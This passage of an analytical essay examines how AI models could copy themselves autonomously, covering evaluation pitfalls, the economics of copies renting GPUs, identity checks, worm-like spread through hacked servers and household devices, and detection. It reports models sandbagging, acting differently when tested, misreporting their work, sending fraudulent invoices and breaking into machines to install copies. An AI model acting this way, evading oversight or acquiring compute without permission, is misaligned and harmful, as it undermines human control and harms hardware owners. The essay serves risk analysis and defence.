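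A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In some RepliBench runs, models noticed that their environment was simulated and refused to continue. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models can change their behaviour to suit the context, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

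The more worrying version is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The AI Security Institute confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to, then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own past tests for signs that they did it unprompted. It found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, though in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. This is only moderately reassuring, because the search relied on an automated monitor that reads what the model writes, and in the institute's trials such monitors became less accurate as tasks grew harder. Replication is a long and difficult task, and a deliberate mistake on it can look much like an honest one.

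Finally, a correct result can become outdated if someone builds a better harness or helps the model directly. On SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, the institute compared models in a basic harness with the best agents built by outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the outside harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The *RepliBench* paper warns that replication could soon become possible through progress on the remaining weak points or with human assistance. A person who passes one identity check for the model removes an obstacle that stopped every model in the study.

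### How a test can overstate the danger

Many of the same design choices can produce a false positive. The target machines are usually easy to compromise. Those in the study by Air and colleagues each had a single, simple security flaw and no further defences, and the Fudan container had no defences at all. In the Shanghai tests, hosted models such as Claude and GPT-4o ran on their developers' servers, and the agent program reached them through an outside connection. Their "copies" were new instances of that program without the model's weights, so the developer could have cut them all off at once.

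Results also depend on what testers count as success. The Fudan figure of 11 systems includes any system that succeeded at least once in ten trials. One success shows that replication is possible but leaves its frequency very uncertain. Even seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 90%. A grader who trusts the agent's own account will also sometimes record a copy that does not exist, since models in the RepliBench runs reported work they had not done. The Fudan team guarded against this by sending each copy a greeting.

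A greeting shows that the copy is running at that moment. The Fudan trials ended within two hours, and nobody tried to find or remove the copies during that time. Such end-to-end tests therefore provide some evidence about the birth rate but almost none about the removal rate, although the reproduction number depends equally on both. They also leave out the cost of keeping a copy running, because the researchers had already paid for the GPUs.

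## Paying for computers: income, rent and identity checks

Outside a laboratory, somebody has to pay for the GPUs. A copy could earn money, rent a server, install another copy there and repeat the process. The replication rate would then depend on how quickly each copy saves enough to rent the next server, and the maximum number of copies would depend on how much paid work and hardware they can find.

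### What a copy costs to run

The memory needed for a model's weights is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Two bytes is common, and compression to one byte or half a byte saves memory but somewhat reduces quality. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, so it needs 54, 27 or 13.5 gigabytes for its weights, plus working memory for the text it is processing. The largest version fits on one 80-gigabyte A100, and the smallest fits on a good gaming card.

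Companies rarely publish the size of their frontier systems. In a 2024 forum debate about rogue copies, participants assumed 10 trillion parameters, or 5,000 gigabytes at half a byte each. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so eight servers could barely hold the weights, and they estimated 8 to 12 servers. Another participant assumed one byte per parameter and allowed for 20 servers.

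Such a copy would have to pass data between servers for every token (a word or part of a word) it handles. The second participant estimated that an ordinary data-centre connection might support about 15,000 tokens a second. If each agent needs 50 tokens a second, the connection could support 300 agents at once. The rent per agent could therefore be modest, but only if the copy found work for all 300.

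The table assumes $2 per GPU-hour.

| Model | GPUs | Rent per day | 30 days in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | $48 | $1,440 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 | $96 | $2,880 |
| Model filling one eight-GPU server | 8 | $384 | $11,520 |
| 10 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 64 to 96 | $3,072 to $4,608 | $92,160 to $138,240 |
| 10 trillion parameters, one byte each | 160 | $7,680 | $230,400 |

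Two dollars an hour is a low price for renting an H100. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a median of $1.60 in November 2026 for a group of GPUs that includes the H100 and the older A100, and $5.45 for the newest generation. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the H100 alone at $2.80 in March 2026. Amazon charged $5.97 per H100 for prepaid eight-GPU servers, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

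Buying the hardware takes far more capital than renting it. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists a single card at $25,000 to $35,000, so eight cost at least $200,000, not including the server. Someone must also take delivery of the hardware and plug it in.

### From income to a second server

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent might come to pay for itself. At first, a human sponsor supplies the money and accounts. The agent becomes self-funding once its expected income covers its costs, including computing, payment fees and failed attempts. Even then, it can be lost if its host shuts down, until it can also set up new instances faster than others take them down. In the last stage, it changes its own code and strategy when platforms change their rules.

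Suppose a copy rents eight GPUs at $2 an hour each, and the provider wants 30 days' rent in advance. The copy must set aside $384 a day to keep its own server and save $11,520 to rent a second one. If it earns $500 a day, it can save $116 a day and needs about 99 days. If it earns $1,000 a day, it can save $616 a day and needs about 19 days. Doubling its income makes it about five times as fast because its own rent stays the same. Spending the money set aside for its own rent on the second server would not help, because it would lose the first one at the end of the month.

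In general, if *y* is the daily income, *c* the daily rent and *P* the advance payment, the waiting time is

*T = P/(y − c)*

Copies that pool their savings have a birth rate of 1/*T*, which is about 0.010 per day if each copy earns $500 a day and 0.053 if each earns $1,000. Without removals, the population doubles in 69 days at the lower income and 13 days at the higher one. If copies last 60 days on average before somebody removes them, the reproduction number is 0.6 at the lower income, so the population dies out, and 3.2 at the higher one, so it grows. For the population to double every three days, as in the earlier worked example, each copy would have to earn about $3,000 a day.

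These results depend heavily on the rent. At SemiAnalysis's price of $2.80, the server costs $538 a day, so a copy that earns $500 a day cannot afford even the server it runs on. At Amazon's price, the server costs $1,146 a day, so a copy that earns $1,000 cannot afford it either.

How fast a copy spreads depends on the ratio of its income to its rent, so a small model does not need to earn much. A copy on one GPU at $2 an hour would spread as fast on $125 a day as the eight-GPU copy does on $1,000. But a small model can do fewer kinds of paid work.

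A human owner may also take a share. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their surplus, because either arrangement lets the developer profit. If the developer takes half the surplus, the wait for each new server doubles. A shared wallet also lets the developer stop the copies by withdrawing the money. The developer can't stop copies with independent wallets this way, but also earns nothing from them.

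### Why income per copy falls

The arithmetic above assumes that the second copy earns as much as the first. That may hold for the first few copies, but they all offer the same services to the same customers. Once they have taken all the work they can get, each new copy mainly takes income from the others.

Suppose the available work is worth a total of $1 million a day and no copy can earn more than $1,000 a day. If nobody shuts any copies down, the population grows exponentially from one copy to 1,000 in four or five months. After that, *N* copies earn $1 million/*N* each. The surplus left after rent shrinks with each new copy, and growth stops at about 2,600 copies, when each earns $384 a day, exactly its rent.

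The copies also compete with legitimate businesses. One commenter in the 2024 debate argued that companies would run the same kind of agent for profit until the price of AI services fell to the cost of the computing, and that a rogue copy could then no longer save for a second server. This is the standard economic argument about competitive markets, and it applies most strongly to open-weight models, which any company can run. It does not cover fraud and other work that lawful businesses will not do, or niches that nobody else has noticed.

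Rents can also rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a rush to rent GPUs around April 2026 and a 40% increase in H100 prices. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. In such a market, a copy with enough money might still find no server to rent, and legitimate customers would outbid a copy that earns little more than its rent.

This ceiling can change. If the rent halves, the same $1 million a day supports twice as many copies, and copies that learn a new trade gain its customers while keeping their old ones. Harm would compound this way if copies spent part of their income on finding new kinds of work and found them faster than competitors drove down the price they could charge.

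### What agents have earned

Tests with real money suggest that AI agents' lawful income still doesn't cover the rent for their computers. The most recent test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, began on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, but the agents could not ask humans for help or seek business by contacting strangers (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

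新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that 15 AI-run businesses made 12 sales in 77 hours and all lost money. Claude made 11 of the sales, for $698, but lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it spent so little that its average loss was only $89.

Claude's sales averaged about $44 per business per day before costs. Renting one GPU at $2 an hour would take $48 a day, and a model as capable as Claude needs more hardware than that. But the businesses ran for only three days, and the advertising may have brought in customers later. The result is better evidence of how quickly an agent can start earning than of how much it could earn after six months.

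*7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a test by the company Bottleneck Labs, had fewer restrictions. Seven agents each received $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as they could. After 72 hours, their only revenue was $5 that one agent had paid itself. They had spent $360 on transactions and around $2,800 on inference. The inference spending came to about $133 per agent per day, even though almost all of the agents were idle most of the time. The company's earlier trial, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, gave an agent a working iPhone app to promote for 24 hours. The app gained five users and no new revenue, and the agent lost $447.

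Longer trials look somewhat better, but people helped in them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a Claude agent in charge of small office shops. The first version lost money, but weeks with a loss largely disappeared after Anthropic upgraded the model and gave it better tools and stricter procedures. The agent still relied on people to deliver goods, stock shelves and rescue it from bad deals, and its customers were mostly Anthropic staff. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that a Gemini agent running a café in Stockholm had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 after about a month, though some of the spending may have been setup costs.

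Simulated businesses are easier to run at a profit. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ran an imaginary vending machine for a year and finished with an average of $15,515, or less than $43 a day.

An agent might do better as a freelancer than as a shopkeeper, since clients bring the work and it doesn't need to advertise. The 2025 Remote Labor Index tested AI agents on real freelance projects, and Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of only 2.5% for a leading agent. Models have improved greatly since, so that figure is out of date. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models yet met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees. Clients may pay for work below that standard, so an agent might still earn an income.

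### Agents meant to support themselves

Some people have deliberately built agents that must earn money to keep running. In early 2026 the developer Sigil Wen released the "automaton", an open-source harness that gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet to pay for its own computing. Wen's description of the project includes the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." TBPN Digest (2026) describes an agent that can rent servers, buy domain names and edit its own code without a human approving each step.

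Reports from individual experiments are mixed and mostly come from the people who ran them. *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026) describes an agent with a server and about $10 that had earned nothing after 12 days. *I gave my AI agent $50* reports that an agent earned the $750 price of a computer by selling digital products. It made $3.55 on the first day. On the second, its owner's post about the experiment drew more than 200,000 views, attention that a hundredth such agent would not get.

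Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* relays a Japanese experiment in which six agents received $600 each. Five ran out of money, and one was still operating after five months. Even if the account is accurate, we can't tell from one survivor in six whether it had a better strategy or better luck.

The average agent's failure is only partly reassuring, because the few agents that succeed can copy themselves. If one agent in a hundred finds a profitable niche, its copies inherit the strategy while the other 99 shut down. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent need only be profitable in a narrow field, or for part of the time. But a narrow field has few customers, so the copies would soon reach the ceiling described above unless they kept finding new fields.

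### How much crime could pay for

Agents that break the law have a larger market. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, or about $45 million a day. If copies captured 1% of that and spent it all on computing at $2 per GPU-hour, they could rent about 1,200 eight-GPU servers, or run about 9,500 copies on one GPU each. The true market is larger, because many victims never report a loss. But criminals have other expenses and compete with one another, and police and banks recover some of the money.

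The earlier example of 1,000 copies that each take $100 a day from victims fits within these limits only if the models are small. After paying for one GPU, each copy would have $52 a day left and could fund another copy in about four weeks. It could not pay for an eight-GPU server.

Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may turn to crime because crime pays better, even if its developer didn't intend it. The Bottleneck Labs test offers some support. Two of the seven agents sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work that nobody had ordered. The testers cancelled the invoices, so the test doesn't show how much the agents would have earned from them.

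### Whether sellers can refuse

Money is useful to a copy only if somebody will sell it computing power. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (May 2024), Segerie called for more attention to the risk. Segerie argued that if a GPU costs $1 an hour, much depends on whether an AI can keep earning that much, because if it can, the number of copies could grow exponentially before levelling off. The discussion that followed was partly about whether society could stop an AI from buying computing power.

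One sceptic conceded that stopping online crime is hard, but argued that stopping criminals from buying large amounts of computing power is relatively easy. The sceptic also argued that a large population of AI copies would be easier to notice and shut down than a small one.

Others replied that a copy does not need a large purchase. To cut it off, authorities would have to control the sale and rental of ordinary eight-GPU servers, which thousands of legitimate customers use. One participant had rented three of them the week before without any identity check. Many GPUs around the world, including gaming cards, were also untracked, and a copy might persuade or pay people to buy them. Even if some countries set strict rules, there would still be sellers in others.

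The participant who made this case at greatest length conceded that the world could probably shut rogue copies out of most of the GPU supply, and that the copies' position would worsen as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully. The participant claimed only that some copies would be hard to eliminate, not that they could rival a well-funded company.

Given that concession, the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Controls on sales can lower the ceiling substantially, though not to zero. They should also work better against more capable models, because a copy that needs 64 to 160 data-centre GPUs with fast connections must place a conspicuous order with one of a limited number of sellers, while a copy that fits on a gaming card can buy from almost anyone.

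### Identity checks for cloud customers

The obvious control is to make customers prove who they are, as banks do under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. Before renting out a GPU, a cloud provider would ask for a name, address and payment details, and verify them against documents or other records. An AI would then need a real person or a convincing false identity for each account, even if the check couldn't recognise it as an AI. Getting past such checks was one of the tasks that models struggled with in RepliBench.

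Qu and colleagues identify this as a choke point for an agent that has money but depends on one account or host. Cryptocurrency only partly solves the problem. Anyone with the right key can use a wallet without proving their identity, and some services accept cryptocurrency for inference or servers, but a provider can still require identification however the agent pays. In response to the claim that central control will prevent such agents, Qu and colleagues say it affects "prevalence, not existence", which is much the same position as in the 2024 concession.

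In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who train large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when the administration changed a year later, and a proposal does not require providers to check anyone. Providers run their own checks, mainly to avoid unpaid bills and fraud, but these vary by company.

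Even if it had taken effect, the proposed rule would have addressed this risk only partly, because it was designed for foreign hackers and foreign AI developers. A copy that rented a server only to run inference would not have triggered the report on training, and one that passed as an American customer would have avoided the foreign-identity requirements. The rule also mostly would not have applied to providers outside the United States. A rule aimed at replication would have to cover every customer who rents enough GPUs to run a capable model, including through resellers, and would therefore burden many small companies and researchers. It would still not cover copies that use hardware without the owner's permission.

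## Spreading by breaking into other computers

A copy that takes over someone else's server needs no income, because the owner pays for the hardware and electricity. Identity checks don't stop it, since the owner has already passed them. The copy in the earlier example, which earned $500 a day, had to save for about 99 days before it could rent a second eight-GPU server, whereas a copy that hacks only needs time to find a suitable machine, break in and install itself. Estimates of the work per machine range from half an hour on a GPU server to about two days on a cheap television box.

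Hacking also affects how long copies last. A cloud provider has little reason to inspect a customer who pays on time, whereas the owner of a hijacked GPU loses the use of expensive hardware and will probably investigate. Compared with renting, hacking should therefore raise the removal rate as well as the birth rate, so the reproduction number could be higher or lower.

### Copying onto a hacked server

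In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested hacking and copying as a single task. The agent started on a machine that held a harness and the weights of a Qwen model. Its prompt contained the address of a second machine and instructions to break in, find login details and set up a working copy there. The second machine ran a small web application in which the researchers had planted one flaw of a common type. The prompt didn't identify the flaw, so the agent had to find it.

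Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4 produced a working copy of Qwen in 2 of 36 runs (6%), Opus 4.5 in 6 of 37 (16%) and Opus 4.6 in 29 of 36 (81%). GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded in 33% of runs, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 19%.

Newer Claude models improved almost entirely at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but moved the weights to it in only 8. Opus 4.5 took full control in all 37 of its runs and moved the weights in 32, but usually failed to get the model to answer. Opus 4.6 moved the weights and got the model to answer in most runs. The targets were so easy to hack that, for these models, the test mainly measured whether they could install software on an unfamiliar machine.

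A population can grow only if the copies can repeat the process. To test this, the researchers saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as the agent had left them, started them in new containers and had them attack targets with different flaws. The success rate fell from 19% at the first target to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, a line of copies that made one attempt at each target would get through all three about once in a thousand tries.

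The copies had not become worse at hacking. They took full control in 94% of runs at the second target and 96% at the third, compared with 64% at the first. They failed more often at the later stages, such as moving the weights and getting the new model to answer. Air and colleagues attribute most failures in the copying stage to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room for text. A better harness might fix both. Each target was different, so we can't tell from the falling rates whether copies get worse from one generation to the next.

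The researchers also ran a chain on ordinary rented servers in four countries, without containers. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first server and did not intervene again. It spread to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 50 minutes per successful hop, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The last copy was working when the researchers stopped the experiment. A single chain shows that three hops in a row are possible, but not how often they would happen. At 33% per hop, the model would complete all three about once in 27 tries.

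### How many targets a copy needs

These rates give a rough idea of how many machines a copy would have to attack to replace itself. If it attacks *n* comparable targets before somebody removes it, and each attack succeeds with probability *p*, it leaves *n × p* new copies on average. This average is its reproduction number, and it reaches 1 when *n* is 1/*p*, which is about 17 targets at a success rate of 6% and 3 at 33%.

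The figure of 17 targets is very uncertain because it comes from only two successes in 36 runs. That result is compatible with a true success rate of about 1.5% to 18%, or between 6 and 65 targets. The 33% rate for Qwen3.6-27B is less uncertain because it comes from 16 successes in 48 runs, which gives a range of 2 to 5 targets.

At Opus 4.6's rate of 81%, a copy would need little more than one target, but this applies only to the first generation. Opus leaves Qwen on the machines it captures, so later generations spread at Qwen's rate. A population could sustain the higher rate only if its members were as good at this task as Opus 4.6 and could run on the machines they captured.

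Time would not be much of an obstacle. Air and colleagues say one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a report by the security company Mandiant in which the median company took 10 days to detect an intruder. A copy that attacked one target an hour for 10 days could make 240 attempts, enough for about 14 new copies even at a 6% success rate.

A copy would probably lack targets. In the experiment, the prompt named the machine to attack, and that machine had a suitable GPU, an easily exploited flaw and no defences. Outside the experiment, a copy would have to search for such machines. The table shows how many servers it would have to check to replace itself, under two assumptions about the share of servers that are as easy to spread to as those in the test.

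| Success rate | Comparable targets needed | Servers to check if 1 in 1,000 is comparable | Servers to check if 1 in 100,000 is comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17 | 17,000 | 1.7 million |
| 33% | 3 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 81% | 1.2 | 1,200 | 120,000 |

Even 1.7 million servers in 10 days is about two a second, which an ordinary scanning program could manage. However, a scanner detects only what a machine reveals from outside. The copy may have to spend minutes or hours on a server to learn whether it has a flaw the copy can use and a good enough GPU behind it. Air and colleagues did not test this search, and they expect it would take a better harness than theirs to succeed.

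The calculation also assumes that targets don't run out. As the population grows, each copy will find fewer machines still open to attack, as happened with Code Red.

### A worm in a simulated company network

Copies of an AI could spread more easily inside a company, where machines are closely connected and one stolen password may open several of them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a study led from the University of Toronto. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices, each with at least one planted security flaw. In each of 15 trials, they released an AI worm on one additional machine and let it run for a week without human help.

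The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single A100. It started with no knowledge of the network. It could install the model on any machine it captured that had a GPU. On the others it installed only the harness, which sent its requests to a machine that had the model, so even a small device that couldn't run the model could attack its neighbours.

On average, the worm correctly identified flaws on 31.3 of the 33 machines, gained administrator access to 23.1 and set up running copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The runs reached 5.1 generations on average and 7 at most, where a copy of a copy counts as the second generation.

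Only 44% of the attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded. In most failures, the model had chosen a sensible attack but written faulty code for it. The worm got much further than this rate suggests because other copies tried again where one had failed. Retrying also changes the calculation above. If a copy succeeds in 6% of attempts and its failures are independent, at least one of ten attempts on the same machine will succeed 46% of the time, so the copy needs to target about two machines instead of 17. But each failed attempt also gives the owner another chance to notice. Some failures are also not independent, because a machine without a usable flaw can't be broken into however often the copy tries.

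Once the worm had administrator access, it set up a running copy 88% of the time. That success rate depended on ready-made tools in the harness for packaging the program and launching it elsewhere. When the model had to write those steps itself, it kept making errors. Guan and colleagues conclude that the harness limits such agents more than the model does.

The worm could also use flaws that became public after its model's training ended. The researchers set up three more machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and gave the worm access to the published information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Unlike Code Red, such a worm can move on to a newly announced flaw when owners fix an old one. Several times, the worm rewrote parts of its own program after a failed attempt.

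However, it spread slowly. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. The number of infected machines rose by about three a day at first, then more slowly as only the harder targets remained, rather than doubling at regular intervals as the growth equation would predict.

How the researchers supplied computing power may explain part of this. They had 30 GPUs for the whole project, so in the main runs every copy sent its requests to a shared pool, including copies on the five machines meant to have their own GPUs. Capturing a machine therefore gave the worm a new base for attacks but no more computing power. In a real outbreak, captured GPUs would add power. But a worm that started with a single GPU might have to wait for answers, so Guan and colleagues say their times may be optimistic.

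The main runs therefore show how the worm spreads when it has enough computing power, but not whether it can secure that power itself. The researchers tested that separately on machines with real GPUs, where the worm installed its model and launched a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Together, the two results make it plausible that a worm could run entirely on hijacked GPUs, but no single run demonstrated this from start to finish over a week.

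The network was also unusually favourable to the worm. Every machine had a usable flaw and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus or other active defences. Many companies divide their networks so that a break-in at one machine exposes only a few others. But the researchers also held the worm back. They gave it no means of hiding and didn't let it use cloud accounts whose passwords it found on captured machines. With those accounts, a worm could rent GPUs at its victim's expense, so a shortage of local hardware would matter less.

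### Televisions and other household devices

If GPU servers are scarce, copies might run on worse hardware that is much more common. Zhou and Freeman studied this possibility in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026. They looked at internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and unbranded Android television boxes, many of which have poor security. To spread across these devices, a model has to fit into their memory and be skilled enough to install itself. Zhou and Freeman tested these two requirements separately.

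*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each to test whether devices with little memory could run a large model together. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for Google's open-weight Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. The researchers divided the model's layers among the boxes, and each box ran its layers and passed the result to the next. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026). At that rate, they would produce roughly 34,000 tokens, or some 25,000 words, a day. The researchers set this up themselves, so the test shows only that the hardware can run such a model.

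They tested the skill of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, by having it get a model running on nine types of hardware, from a small hobbyist board to a computer with a gaming GPU. It succeeded on eight. Ordinary malware would have the most trouble with this step, since each type of hardware needs different software and produces its own errors.

A third experiment combined the steps. Zhou and Freeman connected eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and placed a worm on one of them. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, as 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) reports. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rather than its own weights. Smaller models could carry out many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence.

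Nobody in the study ran the complete cycle on real television boxes. 凤凰网 gives an estimate of 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B to install one new copy, based on the boxes' measured speed. If every copy kept installing new ones without failing, their number would double every 28 to 51 hours. Failed attempts and the search for new devices would lengthen this time, in line with the "doubling time of days" that Zhou and Freeman expect.

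Copies might spread faster with practice. In another test, each new instance of Qwen3.5-9B inherited the code, working environment and short notes of the one before. Installation succeeded 45% of the time in the first generation and between 61% and 84% of the time in the next five. If the same held outside the test, the birth rate would rise as the population spread, which is one way harm can compound. But the new instances inherited half-finished work as well as advice, and part of the gain may come from completing it. Notes on one kind of television box may also be of little use on another. Access to a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, because the small model often failed to produce useful questions.

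### The projection for small models

In these tests, only models too large for household devices could complete the cycle. Zhou and Freeman expect smaller models to become capable enough by the end of 2026. They assume that a group of such devices could run a model of at most about 30 billion parameters, and that replication requires GLM-5.2's level of ability. Small models have improved by 13.7 points a year on the ECI, an index that combines results from many benchmarks. At that pace, the best of them would reach GLM-5.2's level around the end of the year, and replicators small enough for household devices "may be possible soon after".

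The forecast is for the end of the year, which is still some weeks away. Even if a small model reaches GLM-5.2's score by then, that will only partly confirm the forecast, because a general index measures this particular skill indirectly. GLM-5.2 also passed an easier test than a real replicator would face. It installed an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary cloud machines and didn't have to divide a larger one among 15 slow boxes and keep them working together. A small model that only equalled GLM-5.2 might still fail on real devices.

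Other evidence suggests that the forecast could be too cautious about small models. Qwen3.6-27B is already below the 30-billion limit, and in the study by Air and colleagues it completed the whole process in a third of the runs it didn't refuse. It ran on an A100, with a harness that assigned the copying to a second agent. Guan and colleagues' worm also ran on a small model, with a much more elaborate harness. Small models can therefore already replicate on good hardware if somebody prepares the harness well, but nobody has shown that they can do so on devices as weak as television boxes.

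### How far the results apply to real networks

Critics have said the targets were too easy. Security expert O'Reilly told the Guardian that the environments in the Palisade tests had far weaker defenses than real ones. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, made a similar complaint about the Anthropic study, calling the experiment "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had been prompted to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps.

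Air and colleagues acknowledge that real web applications rarely store login details where theirs did, and that real companies have firewalls and intrusion detection. They reply that their study's main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other work shows how quickly hacking ability is advancing. This reasonably defends their finding about installation, which had been the weak point of earlier models, but it doesn't justify using 33% or 81% as a success rate against real servers.

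In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's real systems, in which no flaws had been planted for them. Those models were closed, but open-weight models have also become much better at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can build a complete attack by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. An attacker could therefore build a worm with a capable hacking model that no company can switch off. But breaking into some real systems doesn't show that a model can keep breaking into machines that can run it, without losing copies faster than it makes new ones.

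Suppose the defences cut Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 33% to 3.3%, so that a copy needs about 30 targets instead of 3 to replace itself. If it attacks one target an hour and lasts 10 days, its reproduction number is still about 8. If the owners remove it after one day, the number is about 0.8 and the population dies out. Better defences and faster detection therefore multiply each other's effect. Both cases assume that the copy finds a new target every hour, which is doubtful for GPU servers.

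The objection about missing logins is weaker for household devices, because many real ones are almost as open as those in the test. The Kimwolf botnet had more than 2 million devices at its peak, according to 凤凰网, and its operators did not need a language model to capture them. 华尔街见闻 describes the devices as mostly unbranded television boxes and cheap routers. Criminals have long known how to break into such devices, so the difficulty lies in running the model on them.

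Some critics also suspect AI companies of exaggerating dangers to make their products look powerful. Futurism described Anthropic's decision to withhold its Claude Mythos model as "fearmongering-as-hype". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in warning about GLM-5.3 and small open-weight models, which are free and compete with its own products. This is a good reason to give its researchers' measurements more weight than their forecast. But a commercial motive can't explain the other two experiments, since neither Palisade Research nor the University of Toronto sells a frontier system. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made its own assessment of GLM-5.3 and also found strong hacking abilities.

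Another objection is that hijacked devices provide very little computing power. If AI copies took over as many devices as Kimwolf and used 15 for each copy, there would be about 133,000 copies, but together they would have only the computing power of roughly 40 H100s. Renting that many H100s at $2 an hour each would cost $1,920 a day. The copies could hardly train a better model or do much research. Reaching that number from a single copy would also take about 51 days, even if the number doubled every three days.

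The objection gives strong reason to doubt that such copies would become more and more capable, but weaker reason to doubt that they would do harm. Botnets without any AI already flood websites with traffic and hide the origin of other attacks, and neither requires much thought. An AI population on the same devices could do these things too, and it could adapt when manufacturers changed the devices' software. The number of insecure devices would limit the harm, but that limit could be high, and the copies could be hard to remove.

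Finally, a model is a large file that takes time to move, and an expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* objected that a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes is conspicuous. This helps defenders less when the copy moves between data centres, where the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take about a minute and a half over a 10-gigabit connection. Air and colleagues also note that such large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI. Their agents used several methods, including downloads from Hugging Face that look like anyone else's, so a rule against one method would miss the others.

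The same traffic would stand out in an ordinary office or home. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the 26-billion-parameter model takes up 13 gigabytes, or almost 0.9 gigabytes for each of 15 television boxes. The boxes must keep exchanging data for as long as the model runs, including when nobody is watching television. An internet provider could recognise that pattern if it looked for it. The worm that Guan and colleagues built avoids most of this traffic because only machines with GPUs receive the weights. The other machines exchange short messages with them. These messages are harder to spot, but the whole group depends on a few GPU machines that defenders could find and disconnect.

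## Finding and removing copies

To remove a copy, somebody has to notice it, find out whose hardware it runs on, shut it down and stop it from coming back. The copy can keep replicating until it is shut down, so any delay in noticing or tracing it gives it more time to replicate. In the earlier worked example, where the population doubles every three days if nobody removes copies, each copy sets up about 0.23 new ones a day. That population shrinks only if copies last less than 4.3 days on average. If noticing a copy takes ten days, the population grows even if the remaining steps are instant.

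### Who can act at each step

Several parties may see signs of a copy. A company that hosts a model sees the requests it receives, a cloud provider sees how customers use its servers, and an internet provider sees traffic. The owner of a hijacked machine may notice it running slowly, and police hear from victims of fraud. None of these signs is specific to a runaway AI. The 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents that copy only their text files and call a hosted model. By default, such an agent looks like any other web application that uses a language model. The essay recommends that hosting companies plan to detect servers that call model providers frequently. Many ordinary businesses run such servers, so somebody would still have to investigate each one.

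An internet address usually leads to a provider, and often only that provider knows which customer was using it. Police can get a court order for the customer's details if the provider is in their own country, but otherwise they need help from foreign authorities.

Investigators also need to know who or what is behind the activity. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they wanted a fast way to find out which was responsible.

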